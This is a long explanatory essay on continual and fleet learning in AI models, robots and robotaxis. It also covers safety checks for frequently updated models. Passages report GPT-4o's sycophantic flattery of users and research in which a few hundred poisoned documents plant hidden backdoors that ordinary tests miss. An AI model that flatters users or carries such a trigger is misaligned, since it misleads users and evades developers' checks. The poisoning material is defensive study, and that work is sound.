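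OpenAI then changed its process so that problems with honesty, reliability or personality can block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgment and the trial results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the days after the rollback, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. In that account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several default personalities.

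The sycophancy tests guard against a repeat of that fault. Giving testers more say is probably the more valuable change, since people can notice a problem before anyone has written a test for it. But testers need more working hours than a retraining cycle as short as Cursor's allows.

### Tainted training data

The people who rated GPT-4o's answers meant no harm. But a fleet also learns from users, some of whom may deliberately supply bad records to change the model for everyone else. Researchers call this poisoning. One might expect a few bad records to have little effect among millions of honest ones.

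In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors, hidden faults that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They pre-trained models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 tainted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

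The result was similar for fine-tuning, which is closer to what a fleet does with its records. Whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of tainted examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. In simulations for *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single ordinary user's ratings could shift a model with 7 billion weights for everyone while its benchmark scores held steady, though the effect was much weaker for false facts in open-ended answers. They suspect that honest feedback offers little protection because most of it is unrelated to the attacker's target and so doesn't counteract the shift.

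A growing fleet therefore gains more users who could supply bad records, while the number of bad records needed to do harm stays roughly the same. Diluting them with more good records doesn't make the fleet safer. More encouragingly, a few hundred honest records of a rare problem may also be enough to teach a model something, provided the other records don't contradict them.

These experiments don't show that anyone could do the same to a commercial model. Anthropic, which ran the study of backdoors with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, points out that the pre-training tests involved a simple, low-stakes fault. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds for much larger models or more harmful behavior. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive the full training a commercial model receives afterward.

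Developers can filter records before training, search the trained model for backdoors before release, and train it further on clean data, which slowly weakened the backdoors in one of the experiments. Ordinary test suites help little, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears. Differential privacy limits how much one account can influence the model, but the limit soon becomes too loose if the attacker controls many accounts. Anthropic thinks defenders have some advantage, because attackers must commit to their data first and the developer can then examine both the data and the model. This advantage is smaller if the developer trains on new records every few hours.

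Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, worries more broadly about what a shared model takes in. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he imagined an AI that sends out copies to study different things, such as a new game or Indonesia, and then absorbs what they learn. This could make the central mind much more powerful. But Sutton warned that "you can lose your mind this way", because the new material could contain viruses or hidden goals that change the mind receiving it. He also wondered whether a copy might change so much that the original could no longer take it back in.

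Sutton was speculating about future systems that exchange the contents of their minds directly. The backdoor experiments are a small example of what he fears, since a little outside material gave a model a behavior that its usual tests wouldn't reveal. Fleets that pool text are less exposed to this risk than the AI he imagined, because the developer chooses the records and can read them, but can't read changed weights.

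### Safety rules for a model that keeps changing

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel argues that many proposals for regulating AI assume a developer finishes a model, checks it and then releases it. If the model changes every day in response to millions of sessions, a check before the first release provides little information about the version people are using a month later. He suggests that governments wanting safety evaluations inspect developers monthly or quarterly. He also thinks it would be a mistake to settle on rules now, before anyone knows how the technology will work.

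Patel sees the same assumption in alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. Almost all current techniques try to make a frozen set of weights behave well, and he knows of little research on keeping a model's behavior sound through constant updates. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warns that many alignment techniques assume a single base model that doesn't change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a model's skills and its learned refusals of harmful requests are stored in the same weights, so learning new tasks can overwrite the refusals.

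Patel is right that a single assessment goes out of date, but his claim that the moment between training and release will lose its meaning applies mainly to copies whose weights change while they work. In fleet learning today, each retraining cycle still produces a finished set of weights that the developer can test before release, as Cursor does.

Checks before release are worth keeping because they can catch a fault before it harms any user. If a developer released an update every day but inspected the model only quarterly, a fault that arrived the day after an inspection could stay in every copy for three months. Rolling back an update cannot undo some harms, for instance if a model has already helped someone make a weapon.

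A developer that updates daily can't do a full assessment each time, but it can run quick automated tests on every version and a thorough assessment at longer intervals. The quick tests should compare each update with a fixed older version as well as its immediate predecessor. If a developer accepts any update that scores no more than 0.5% below its predecessor, 90 updates that each lose the full 0.5% would all pass, but the score would fall to 0.995^90, or about 64%, of its original value. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* proposes going further by letting a system learn in a sandbox before release to see how its behavior changes, then monitoring it in use.

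Thorough assessments are hard to do often. Anthropic finished a round of evaluations in 2024 three days past its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). Monthly inspections like those Patel suggests would probably have to be much lighter.

Anthropic's rules already resemble his proposal in some respects. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires the company to publish Risk Reports on its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the interval as three to six months. The policy also has rules for updates on individual models between reports. Under its recommendations for the whole industry, one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers wouldn't need a new one for each release.

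The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to check models that pose systemic risks both before and after release. According to the law firm BCLP, they must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market, and must review their safety framework at least every 12 months. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, says they must complete a full risk assessment before release, monitor the model afterward, and assess the risks again before updating the report. Since the second assessment is tied to the report, a developer that makes small changes every day probably doesn't have to repeat it for each one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's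 rules on these models from August 2, 2026, with powers that include demanding access to a model and ordering its recall.

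## How quickly a lesson reaches the copies

While the developer tests an update, every copy keeps making the mistakes that the update would fix. Before testing, it also takes time to find out whether the work was right, gather enough similar cases to learn from and train the model. A lesson can also just miss the date on which the developer stops collecting records for the next update. If the developer closes its collection every P days and needs another L days to release the update, a recorded lesson reaches the copies after L days at best, L + P days at worst and L + P/2 days on average.

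A faster cycle helps little when the outcome is slow to appear. If an audit takes five months to reveal a mistake, cutting the rest of the delay from a month to a day only shortens the total from six months to about five. Even in programming, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks and users return only every few hours or less often. But the feedback should also become more informative, because the user will judge a complete result rather than a single edit.

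### From hours to months

Cursor's two models have the shortest delays, at two to five hours. Robots collect cases more slowly because they have to carry out each attempt physically. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) cites work that reduced the real-world attempts needed to learn grasping from 580,000 to 5,000. Ten robot arms each making an attempt every 30 seconds, day and night, would need about 20 days to make 580,000 attempts and about four hours to make 5,000.

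For general models, the best public clue is the gap between the end of the training data and the release. The figures below measure that gap from the end of the cutoff month. They come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's release date comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

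| System | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step |
| Cursor Composer | About 5 hours | One whole retraining cycle |
| Ten robot arms (illustration) | 4 hours to 20 days | Collecting attempts only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 weeks | End of training data to release |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18 weeks | End of training data to release |
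| GPT-6 Astra | 18 weeks | End of training data to release |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 19 weeks | End of training data to release |

These cutoffs apply to a model's information about the world. A developer may have fine-tuned the model on later records of use, so the true delay for some lessons could be shorter.

New models often come out within three months of the last one. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after 12 weeks, and Fable 5.2 came ten weeks later. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and Astra eight weeks after that. But a new release doesn't always contain newer data. systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models* dates Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to April 16, May 28 and June 9, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for all three. Fable 5.2 seems to have the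 same June cutoff as Fable 5.1. In the Fable line, training data could therefore not include something that first happened on February 1 until Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, seven months later. The same release could include something from the end of June after only two months.

### A supplier's dates

Suppose five copies work on a project for 15 working days, and each starts a new session every morning. One supplier writes dates with the day first, so 03/04 means April 3, but the copies read it as March 4. Each copy misreads one date a day until it learns the supplier's format. On the morning of day 2, a colleague corrects one copy.

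| Where the lesson goes | When copies can use it | Errors after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Context, new session each day | At once, but only that copy and only on day 2 | 69 |
| Context, one session kept open | At once, but only that copy | 56 |
| Shared notes | Day 3, all five copies | 4 |
| Daily update that learns from one correction | Day 3, the whole fleet | 4 |
| Daily update that needs 30 corrections | Day 8, the whole fleet | 29 |
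| Quarterly release | After the project ends | 69 |

Notes work as well here as the best possible daily update, provided every copy reads and follows them. The more realistic daily update does much worse because the copies must first make the errors it learns from, and even this result assumes that someone corrects every error. A quarterly release can't help the project at all, but it has an advantage later, when other firms buy from the same supplier and their copies have never seen the notes.

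### What limits faster cycles

A shorter cycle has fewer records to learn from. The random error in an average of n rewards is proportional to 1/√n, so if a developer splits one day's records into 24 hourly updates, the average behind each update is about five times (√24) as noisy. Smaller training steps let the noise average out over many updates, but then the model learns less from each one. This is why Composer's training needs such large batches.

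Noise slows down testing too. To have a good chance of detecting a difference d in a success rate p, a trial needs roughly

16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

sessions for each version. If 80% of Composer's edits survived before its retraining and about 82% afterward, as in the earlier example, that is about 7,700 edits per version. Cursor can collect these quickly. A rare task with 125 usable examples a day would need four months to supply both groups, and detecting a difference a tenth as large would take 100 times as many examples.

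Each cycle also has a fixed cost, F, for training and testing. Say that one day's lessons, once released, save users an amount g every day. With a release every P days, lessons wait P/2 days on average for the next one, so the total cost per day is

F/P + gP/2,

which is lowest when P = √(2F/g). If a cycle costs $1 million and a day's lessons are worth $20,000 a day, the best interval is ten days. Cutting the cost of a cycle to a quarter would only halve the interval. This leaves out safety testing that can't be hurried at any price. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add such tests after deciding that the model might reach its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

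### Forgetting older skills

Each update can also overwrite older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. A model with two weights, u and v, is enough to show how this happens.

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, that both start at 0. An old skill works perfectly when u = 0, and a new one works perfectly when u + v = 1. Training on the new skill alone reduces the error ½(u + v − 1)², whose slope is the same for both weights, so they rise together and stop at u = v = ½. The model now performs the new skill perfectly but has become worse at the old one. Training didn't reach u = 0, v = 1, which would have served both skills, because nothing in the new records penalized moving u away from 0.

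With old examples mixed in, the usual remedy, the combined error is

½u² + ½(u + v − 1)²,

and training on it leads to u = 0, v = 1. Real models have many more weights and so more room for such solutions, though some skills do conflict.

Mixing in old material makes training more expensive. If a share r of the material is old, the developer processes 1 ÷ (1 − r) times as much text to cover the same new records. The 20% share that Covenant-72B's developers used means processing 25% more text, and an 80% share would mean processing five times as much. The developer also needs to keep old records, which deletion requests and retention limits can prevent, and to remove those that have become wrong. For example, a model that trains on last year's tax returns alongside this year's may relearn last year's rates. Any skill missing from the old sample can still fade.

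### Losing the ability to learn

Repeated training can leave a network less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause affects a common type of unit that outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs. If training pushes z below zero for every input the unit receives, its output is always zero and small changes to its weights have no effect. Training then has no signal for changing those weights, so the unit stays inactive. Many large language models use smoother units, which should suffer less from this problem, but it is unclear how well a commercial model would keep learning after hundreds of consecutive updates.

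A developer can avoid accumulated wear by starting each update from the same older set of weights and training on all the records collected since. After n updates, the developer has processed n(n + 1)/2 batches of records, compared with n if each update builds on the last. For four quarterly updates, that is 10 batches instead of 4. For 365 daily updates, it is 66,795 instead of 365, or 183 times as many. This method is therefore practical for slow update cycles but mostly impractical for daily ones.

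### The case for never stopping

How much a delay costs depends on how quickly a released model goes out of date. Behdin and colleagues identify four sources of change after release:

1. The model's own actions change its surroundings. When a ride service sends a driver across town, it also changes which drivers are free for the next passenger.
2. Conditions change for other reasons, such as a new season, a new regulation or wear in a robot's joints.
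3. The goal changes, because managers or regulators now want something different from the same work.
4. Situations arise that the training never covered, including rare ones with very bad consequences.

A frozen model gets worse until the developer retrains it. If its quality falls by d points a day and a new release restores it every P days, the average loss is dP/2 points. At a tenth of a point a day, the average loss is about 4.6 points with quarterly updates and 0.05 with daily ones.

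Behdin and colleagues conclude that a system should keep learning after release whenever it receives a trustworthy reward and cannot perform perfectly. They exempt systems such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed controller fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning adapts. Their main commercial examples are Cursor Tab and Lyft, whose system for matching riders with drivers began learning from live results in 2021 and brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Lyft tested the system by alternating between matching methods and comparing the results.

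Both examples involve narrow decisions with quick feedback, and Cursor Tab is also an ordinary retraining cycle with very short steps. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining counts as continual learning, but they want the system to decide when and how to update. Their commercial evidence supports shortening the delay more than it supports letting the system make that decision. They answer safety concerns by noting that a fixed model can become unsafe as conditions change. This is a good reason to keep updating, but it doesn't make an untested update safe, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version.

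### Notes as a bridge between releases

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay subtitled *When Memories Get Good*, argues that long context and well-kept notes can do most of this work. After each task, the copy writes short memories that stay in its context and longer documentation that it can look up when needed. The essay supposes a million-token context, with half of it reserved for the current task. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill the other half in

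500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

With 1,000 new tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. By then, a new model arrives, perhaps with a longer context, and inherits the notes and compresses them. The essay says that these numbers are invented and that 1,000 tokens per task is generous.

Actual releases leave a little less room for new notes. Fable's context stayed at a million tokens from Fable 5 to 5.2, so any new space had to come from compression. If each new model halves the notes it inherits and releases come 84 days apart, as Fable 5 and 5.1 did, the notes' peak length eventually settles at twice what the copy adds between releases. To stay under 500,000 tokens, the copy can add about 3,000 tokens (1,650 words by Anthropic's conversion) a day. That seems ample for most office jobs, since the details can go into the documentation.

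Unlike lessons in the weights, notes also cost money every time the model reads them. Fable 5.1 costs $0.25 per million tokens for text it has recently processed and stored. At that price, an agent that takes 1,000 steps a day and rereads 500,000 tokens of memories at each step would cost $125 a day in rereading. The same reading would have cost $500 with Fable 5.

The essay suggests training models to keep better notes by giving the notes to fresh copies and rewarding the notes if those copies do well. The tests would include unrelated tasks so that models also learn when to ignore a note. Long notes would lose points.

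Of the four kinds of change, notes work best for those that someone can state, such as a new tax rate or a manager's new priority. They work less well for slow wear in a robot's joint, which slightly changes every movement before anyone can describe it, and they can't convey skills like playing the saxophone at all. The essay accepts that greater general ability still has to come from the next model. That hardly matters for the three-week project, because the lesson about dates takes one sentence.

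### Models that stay inside the lab

The delay is longest for a model the public can't use. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel notes that Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 but released it only in June. If models learned mainly from use, he argues, those four months would give a competitor whose weaker model was already public time to catch up.

Internal use does produce some experience. If a lab's 5,000 employees each used a model as much as 20 customers do, the lab would gather as much experience as 100,000 customers provide, although nearly all of it would concern software and AI research. A lab can also learn from the public's use of its older models. It would mainly miss the tasks the older models can't do well enough for anyone to try, and the mistakes that only the new model makes.

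Anthropic has since reduced the loss by releasing the same underlying model in two forms. It offers everyone Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and offers Mythos to approved organizations in those fields. Records from Fable's users could in principle improve both, but they would contain little of the work that the safeguards block. Patel expects labs to feel pressure to release their best models sooner, and that pressure would push them to cut back on the kind of safety testing that delayed Astra.

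## What robot and car fleets have shown

Lessons take time to reach the copies, but a larger fleet might make up for the delay by gathering experience faster. Robot researchers can test this by giving the same task to one robot, four or 96 and comparing the results. Three studies each trained a shared model on the work of a fleet of two-armed robots: *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, January 2026), *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026).

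All three studies used robots from AGIBOT, a Chinese manufacturer whose researchers took part in the work, so the results may not carry over to other machines. In each, the model took in camera images and a written instruction, such as "Fold the cloth", and produced arm movements. It had learned from human demonstrations before the fleet began to contribute.

### From one robot to four

Scalable Online Post-training (SOP) tested the effect of fleet size by having one, two or four robots restock grocery shelves for three hours, with a person taking over when a robot was about to fail. The robots sent recordings of their attempts and these corrections to a central computer, which used them and older demonstrations to train the shared model. New weights usually reached the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, and each robot switched to them between attempts.

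| Robots | Success after three hours | Minutes to reach 80% success | Robot-minutes to reach 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 287 |

Four robots finished 12 points above one robot and reached 80% success 2.4 times sooner. That is less than the fourfold gain a linear speedup would have given, although Pan and colleagues describe the speedup as approximately linear. The last column shows robot time, which is the minutes multiplied by the number of robots. The four robots needed 65% more robot time than the single robot to reach 80% success.

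If each success rate comes from 200 attempts, as in the study's main restocking test, chance could explain the gap between two robots and four, but is unlikely to explain the gap between one and four. In the main test, ten robots divided three kinds of work while training one model. The model succeeded in 94% of attempts to restock, 96% to fold a T-shirt and 98% to assemble a cardboard box.

The study also compared two kinds of experience, starting from a model trained on only half of the usual demonstrations. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. If four robots worked throughout, SOP took 12 robot-hours, and each robot-hour improved the model about 40 times as much as an hour of demonstrations. Corrections start from mistakes that this particular model makes, which seldom appear in demonstrations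 of a person doing the task well. Improvement would surely slow once the model had stopped making the common mistakes.

AGIBOT (2026) adds that when it moved robots to new sites, their success rate and speed dropped, then recovered after a few hours of further training. The company gives no figures for this test. Even with a model trained on a fleet's experience, the robots evidently still had something to learn at each new site.

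### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

Wang, Li and colleagues trained one model on eight tasks. Four involved restocking shelves, and the other four, making tea, juice and cocktails and packing shoes, took three to five minutes each. The model first learned from 652.5 hours of stored recordings, which included demonstrations, attempts by earlier models and sessions in which people deliberately explored failures. Sixteen robots then worked for four hours, which added about 60 robot-hours. People could step in to correct them.

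In a task this long, the model can't learn much from a reward at the end about which early movements helped. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate, at any point in an attempt, how well the attempt was likely to turn out. The network predicts a distribution of outcomes because an average would hide a rare but repeatable success among many failures. On the long tasks, the final score was 91% with this network and 78% with one that predicted a single number.

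The model's average score across all eight tasks was 76% after it had only imitated demonstrations, 88% after reinforcement learning on the stored recordings, and 95% after the fleet's four hours of live work. The live work therefore accounted for seven of the 19 points gained. It helped most on the long tasks, where the score rose from 79% to 91%.

For those tasks, the score is an average over steps, not the share of drinks the robots finished. A step completed with a small flaw or after one retry earns half a point. A robot with a 91% chance of passing each step would complete five steps in a row 62% of the time and eight steps 47% of the time. The robots probably finished more often than that, because they lost some points on steps they did complete.

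More experience did not make up for a weaker method. A model that imitated human corrections, also with about 60 robot-hours of new data, averaged 85%. A model trained with RECAP, another reinforcement learning method, also averaged 85% after two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because these methods used less of the stored data and its many failures. Every run used 16 robots, so the study can't show what a smaller or larger fleet would have learned.

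### How failures choose the lessons

Yu, Yu and colleagues used the largest fleet, with up to 96 robots. Their hardest task was packing a phone, its charger and other items into a box and closing the lid, which takes two to three minutes. Demonstrations and human corrections brought the model to a success rate of 79.2%. After that, people no longer showed the robots what to do.

1. The robots attempt the task on their own. An operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure and resets the scene.
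2. Recordings of successes go into a shared store. The model never imitates a failure.
3. For each failure, the software takes up to three seconds of video and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searches the store for the ten successes that contain the most similar moments.
4. Training draws more often on those moments, including about a second before and after each one.
5. The robots receive the updated model and continue.

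Suppose a robot keeps adjusting the lid until it topples off the box. The recording of this failure shows that the robots need more training with lids, but not what the robot should have done. A recording of another robot succeeding provides the movements to imitate.

The software keeps a priority for every short clip in the store and updates it after each search:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the clip inside a matched stretch.

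A new clip starts with a priority of 0.5. If it matches in every search, its priority climbs toward 1 ÷ (1 − 0.88), or about 8.3, and training then uses it about 17 times as often as a new clip. Once the robots stop failing at that step, the priority halves every five or six searches, so training shifts to whatever they now get wrong.

With 16 robots, this choice of lessons brought the model to 86.7% on phone packing, compared with 64.2% when training drew evenly on all the successes. The lower figure is well below the starting point, even though the model had imitated only successes. Most of a successful recording shows steps that the model already performs well, and repeatedly training on a limited set of them may have made it worse at other skills.

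Yu and colleagues also varied how often the robots received new weights. Updating every 500 training steps gave the best result, 86.7%, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500. Very frequent updates may have left too little experience from each version, while infrequent updates kept the robots working with an outdated model.

### Small fleets and human help

Yu and colleagues tested each model with 120 attempts on two robots that were the same type as the rest but had supplied no training data. With a fleet of 96 robots, the success rate for phone packing reached 98.3%. With the smallest fleet for each task, the model ended up worse than it started.

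| Task | Start | Smallest fleet | Eight robots | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Folding a T-shirt | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 94.2% | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 95.0% | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 75.0% | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 70.8% | 98.3% (96 robots) |

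The drops for flowers and T-shirts are small enough that they could be due to chance, but those for phone charging and phone packing are too large for that. With eight robots, performance on stool assembly and phone packing was still below where it started. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet doesn't collect enough varied successes to match the failures it runs into. A company with a handful of robots could therefore make its model worse by training it on the robots' work, and would need to test every update before using it.

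In phone packing, the gains from using more than 16 robots look small when measured by success rate, as one would expect from diminishing returns, but larger when measured by failures. The two test robots failed 16 times in 120 attempts after training with 16 robots, nine times with 32, six times with 64 and twice with 96. The drop from six failures to two could be luck, but the overall decline is too large to be explained that way.

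In the earlier stage, when the researchers used human corrections, larger fleets didn't keep improving results in this way. Phone charging stayed at 59.2% when the fleet grew from four robots to eight. When it grew from eight to 16, phone packing rose only from 65.0% to 67.5%, and stool assembly fell from 80.0% to 63.3%. Yu and colleagues suspect that people couldn't watch and correct so many robots properly. When the researchers trained on the corrections from all fleet sizes together, phone packing rose to 79.2%, but phone charging (60.0%) and stool assembly (81.7%) were barely above their best earlier results.

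Dropping the corrections removed only some of the human work. Operators still judged each attempt, reset the scene and watched for safety. The 96 robots finished about 24 attempts a minute, so about every two and a half seconds somebody had to mark a result and put a phone, a charger and a box back in place. Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 robots were moving at any one time. Faults took up 1.3% of robot time, so most of the idle time came from resets and other pauses. In a real shop, customers empty the shelves, which should reduce the need for resets, but someone or something still has to judge whether the robot did the job.

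A fault interrupted part of the fleet every 22 minutes on average. The other robots kept working because the system didn't wait for every robot before updating the model. Yu and colleagues replayed the day's log and found that if each update had waited for one attempt from every robot, the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts.

Robots' records also take up more space than their updated weights, the opposite of the pattern for language models. A typical recording of one phone-packing attempt takes up 1.58 gigabytes, twice as much as the 780 megabytes of updated weights that SOP sent to its robots. At that size, the 9,834 attempts in the 96-robot run would fill about 15.5 terabytes. A company with robots on slow connections would have more reason than a chatbot developer to consider federated averaging, if the robots had enough computing power to train on site.

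### More robots or more data

In the formula T × k / N, extra copies help only by gathering experience sooner. They could also help by adding variety, since robots differ slightly in calibration and wear and have different surroundings and operators. To measure the value of this variety, researchers would have to change the number of robots while keeping total experience the same.

None of the three studies gave fleets of different sizes the same total experience. Yu and colleagues gave every robot the same working time, so the 96-robot fleet collected roughly 660 robot-hours of experience, about six times as much as the fleet of 16. A fair comparison between fleets of eight and 96 would have required the eight robots to work for about 82 hours each, or the 96 to stop after 34 minutes.

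SOP's results allow a rough comparison at equal robot time, since four robots working for 45 minutes total the same robot-minutes as one robot working for three hours. The single robot reached 80% success within three hours, but the four robots were still below 80% at 45 minutes and needed another 27 minutes to get there. The larger fleet therefore showed no advantage at equal robot time. This comparison may be unfair to the larger fleet, because in those 45 minutes the central computer had only a quarter as long to train the model.

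Yu and colleagues' experiments with human corrections suggest that variety matters. When the model was trained on corrections from a single robot, its success rate at assembling a stool on the two test robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. A shortage of data doesn't easily explain such a large drop, though it might explain a lack of improvement. The researchers suspect that the model overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Adding even a second or third robot might prevent much of this, in which case the ninetieth would mainly add working hours.

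Robot-hours are also a crude measure. Luo Jianlan, AGIBOT's chief scientist, points out that some companies count video, while others count whole attempts, simulations or repeated recordings of a single task. In an interview published by Cheng in *Robotics will not get its "GPT moment" by following LLMs*, he argues that a model that fits its data better may not succeed more often in use. He would judge a fleet by whether each new site takes less effort than the last, and says nobody can yet calculate how much data that requires.

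### How Tesla and Waymo collect experience

Car companies have far more experience to draw on. Tesla gets most of its data from cars that customers own and drive. A car can't upload everything its cameras record, so its software selects which moments to send. The 2016 radar plan relied on comparing the car's computer with the driver, and Tesla has since applied the principle to video. Braking that the software didn't predict, or an object that it detects only intermittently, can trigger a short recording. Engineers can also request more examples from the fleet of a situation that the model handles badly, so failures help determine the training data, as they do for the phone-packing robots.

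Total distance is a poor guide to the amount of training data because the cars send only selected video. Three billion miles at an average of 30 miles an hour is 100 million hours of driving. If each car sent ten seconds of video for every ten hours of driving, Tesla would receive about 28,000 hours of video. That could be excellent material if the triggers are good. But when the driver and the software both overlook a hazard, they don't disagree, so nothing may trigger an upload.

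Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs a much smaller fleet of robotaxis with no one at the wheel.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | Mostly owners, often with the software assisting | The software |
| Distance | Several billion miles with the software assisting | 271 million driverless miles |
| Main sensors | Cameras | Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light |
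| What a typical record adds | What a person did where the software would have done something else | What happened after the software's own decision |

Waymo's distance is the company's own figure from September 2026, reported in Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Tesla's total is more than ten times as large, but Waymo offered driverless rides to the public first, in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the car.

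The amount of data alone therefore didn't decide which company succeeded first. Waymo also made the problem easier, so its lead doesn't show that its data was better. Its cars carry more sensors and stay in areas the company has mapped in detail, and staff can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck. Tesla is trying to build a system that works almost anywhere with cheaper equipment.

### Driverless miles and crashes

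Waymo's service has grown quickly. It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger, which earned nothing but still added driving experience. Across all its cities, the company drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

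The best independent evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million Waymo miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception.

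Waymo's own figures are more favorable. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that in September the company claimed 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841. That works out to about 185 such crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's claim of a 95% reduction in serious crashes. The percentages cover different kinds of crash, so they don't show that the cars became safer between July and September.

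Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet expanded, while the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. A fleet's total crashes can rise even as its driving gets safer if it covers enough extra miles, and Waymo's cars must have driven more than three times as far.

If the cars learned from each other's driving, their crash rate should fall, but a falling rate doesn't prove that they did. Over the same period, engineers can change the software and sensors, and the company can choose easier or harder roads. Robot researchers can retrain the same model on data from fewer robots and compare the results, but there is no such comparison for a whole city's crash rate. Tesla's record is even harder to interpret because when a person supervises the software, either the person or the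 software may have prevented a crash.

### A teenager's 20 hours

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared these fleets with a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. He estimated that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting the 16 years the teenager spent learning how objects and people move.

The ratio depends heavily on what counts as experience. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles took about 13.6 million hours, or 680,000 times as long as the teenager's practice. Counting all sixteen years of the teenager's waking life, about 93,000 hours, reduces the ratio to about 145. Tesla's larger total would bring it closer to Patel's range, as would including the supervised and simulated driving Waymo did before its cars went driverless.

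None of these totals measures how much driving the models needed to learn. Waymo's cars could already drive without a person before they began accumulating driverless miles, and much of that distance therefore reflects how widely the company uses its model. A proper comparison would need the smallest amount of data that produces a competent driver, which neither company has published. The teenager clearly learns more efficiently, but nobody can say by how much.

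A large fleet can learn inefficiently from each mile because it drives so many. Twenty hours at 20 miles an hour is 400 miles, which Waymo's cars together cover in about a minute. Most of those miles are uneventful and do little to improve the model. The fleet's advantage comes from events that a single driver almost never encounters. At the rate in the insurers' study, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year has a crash about once in 20 years. Waymo's fleet, at its own lower rate, has about 64 every quarter and can record each of them from several angles.

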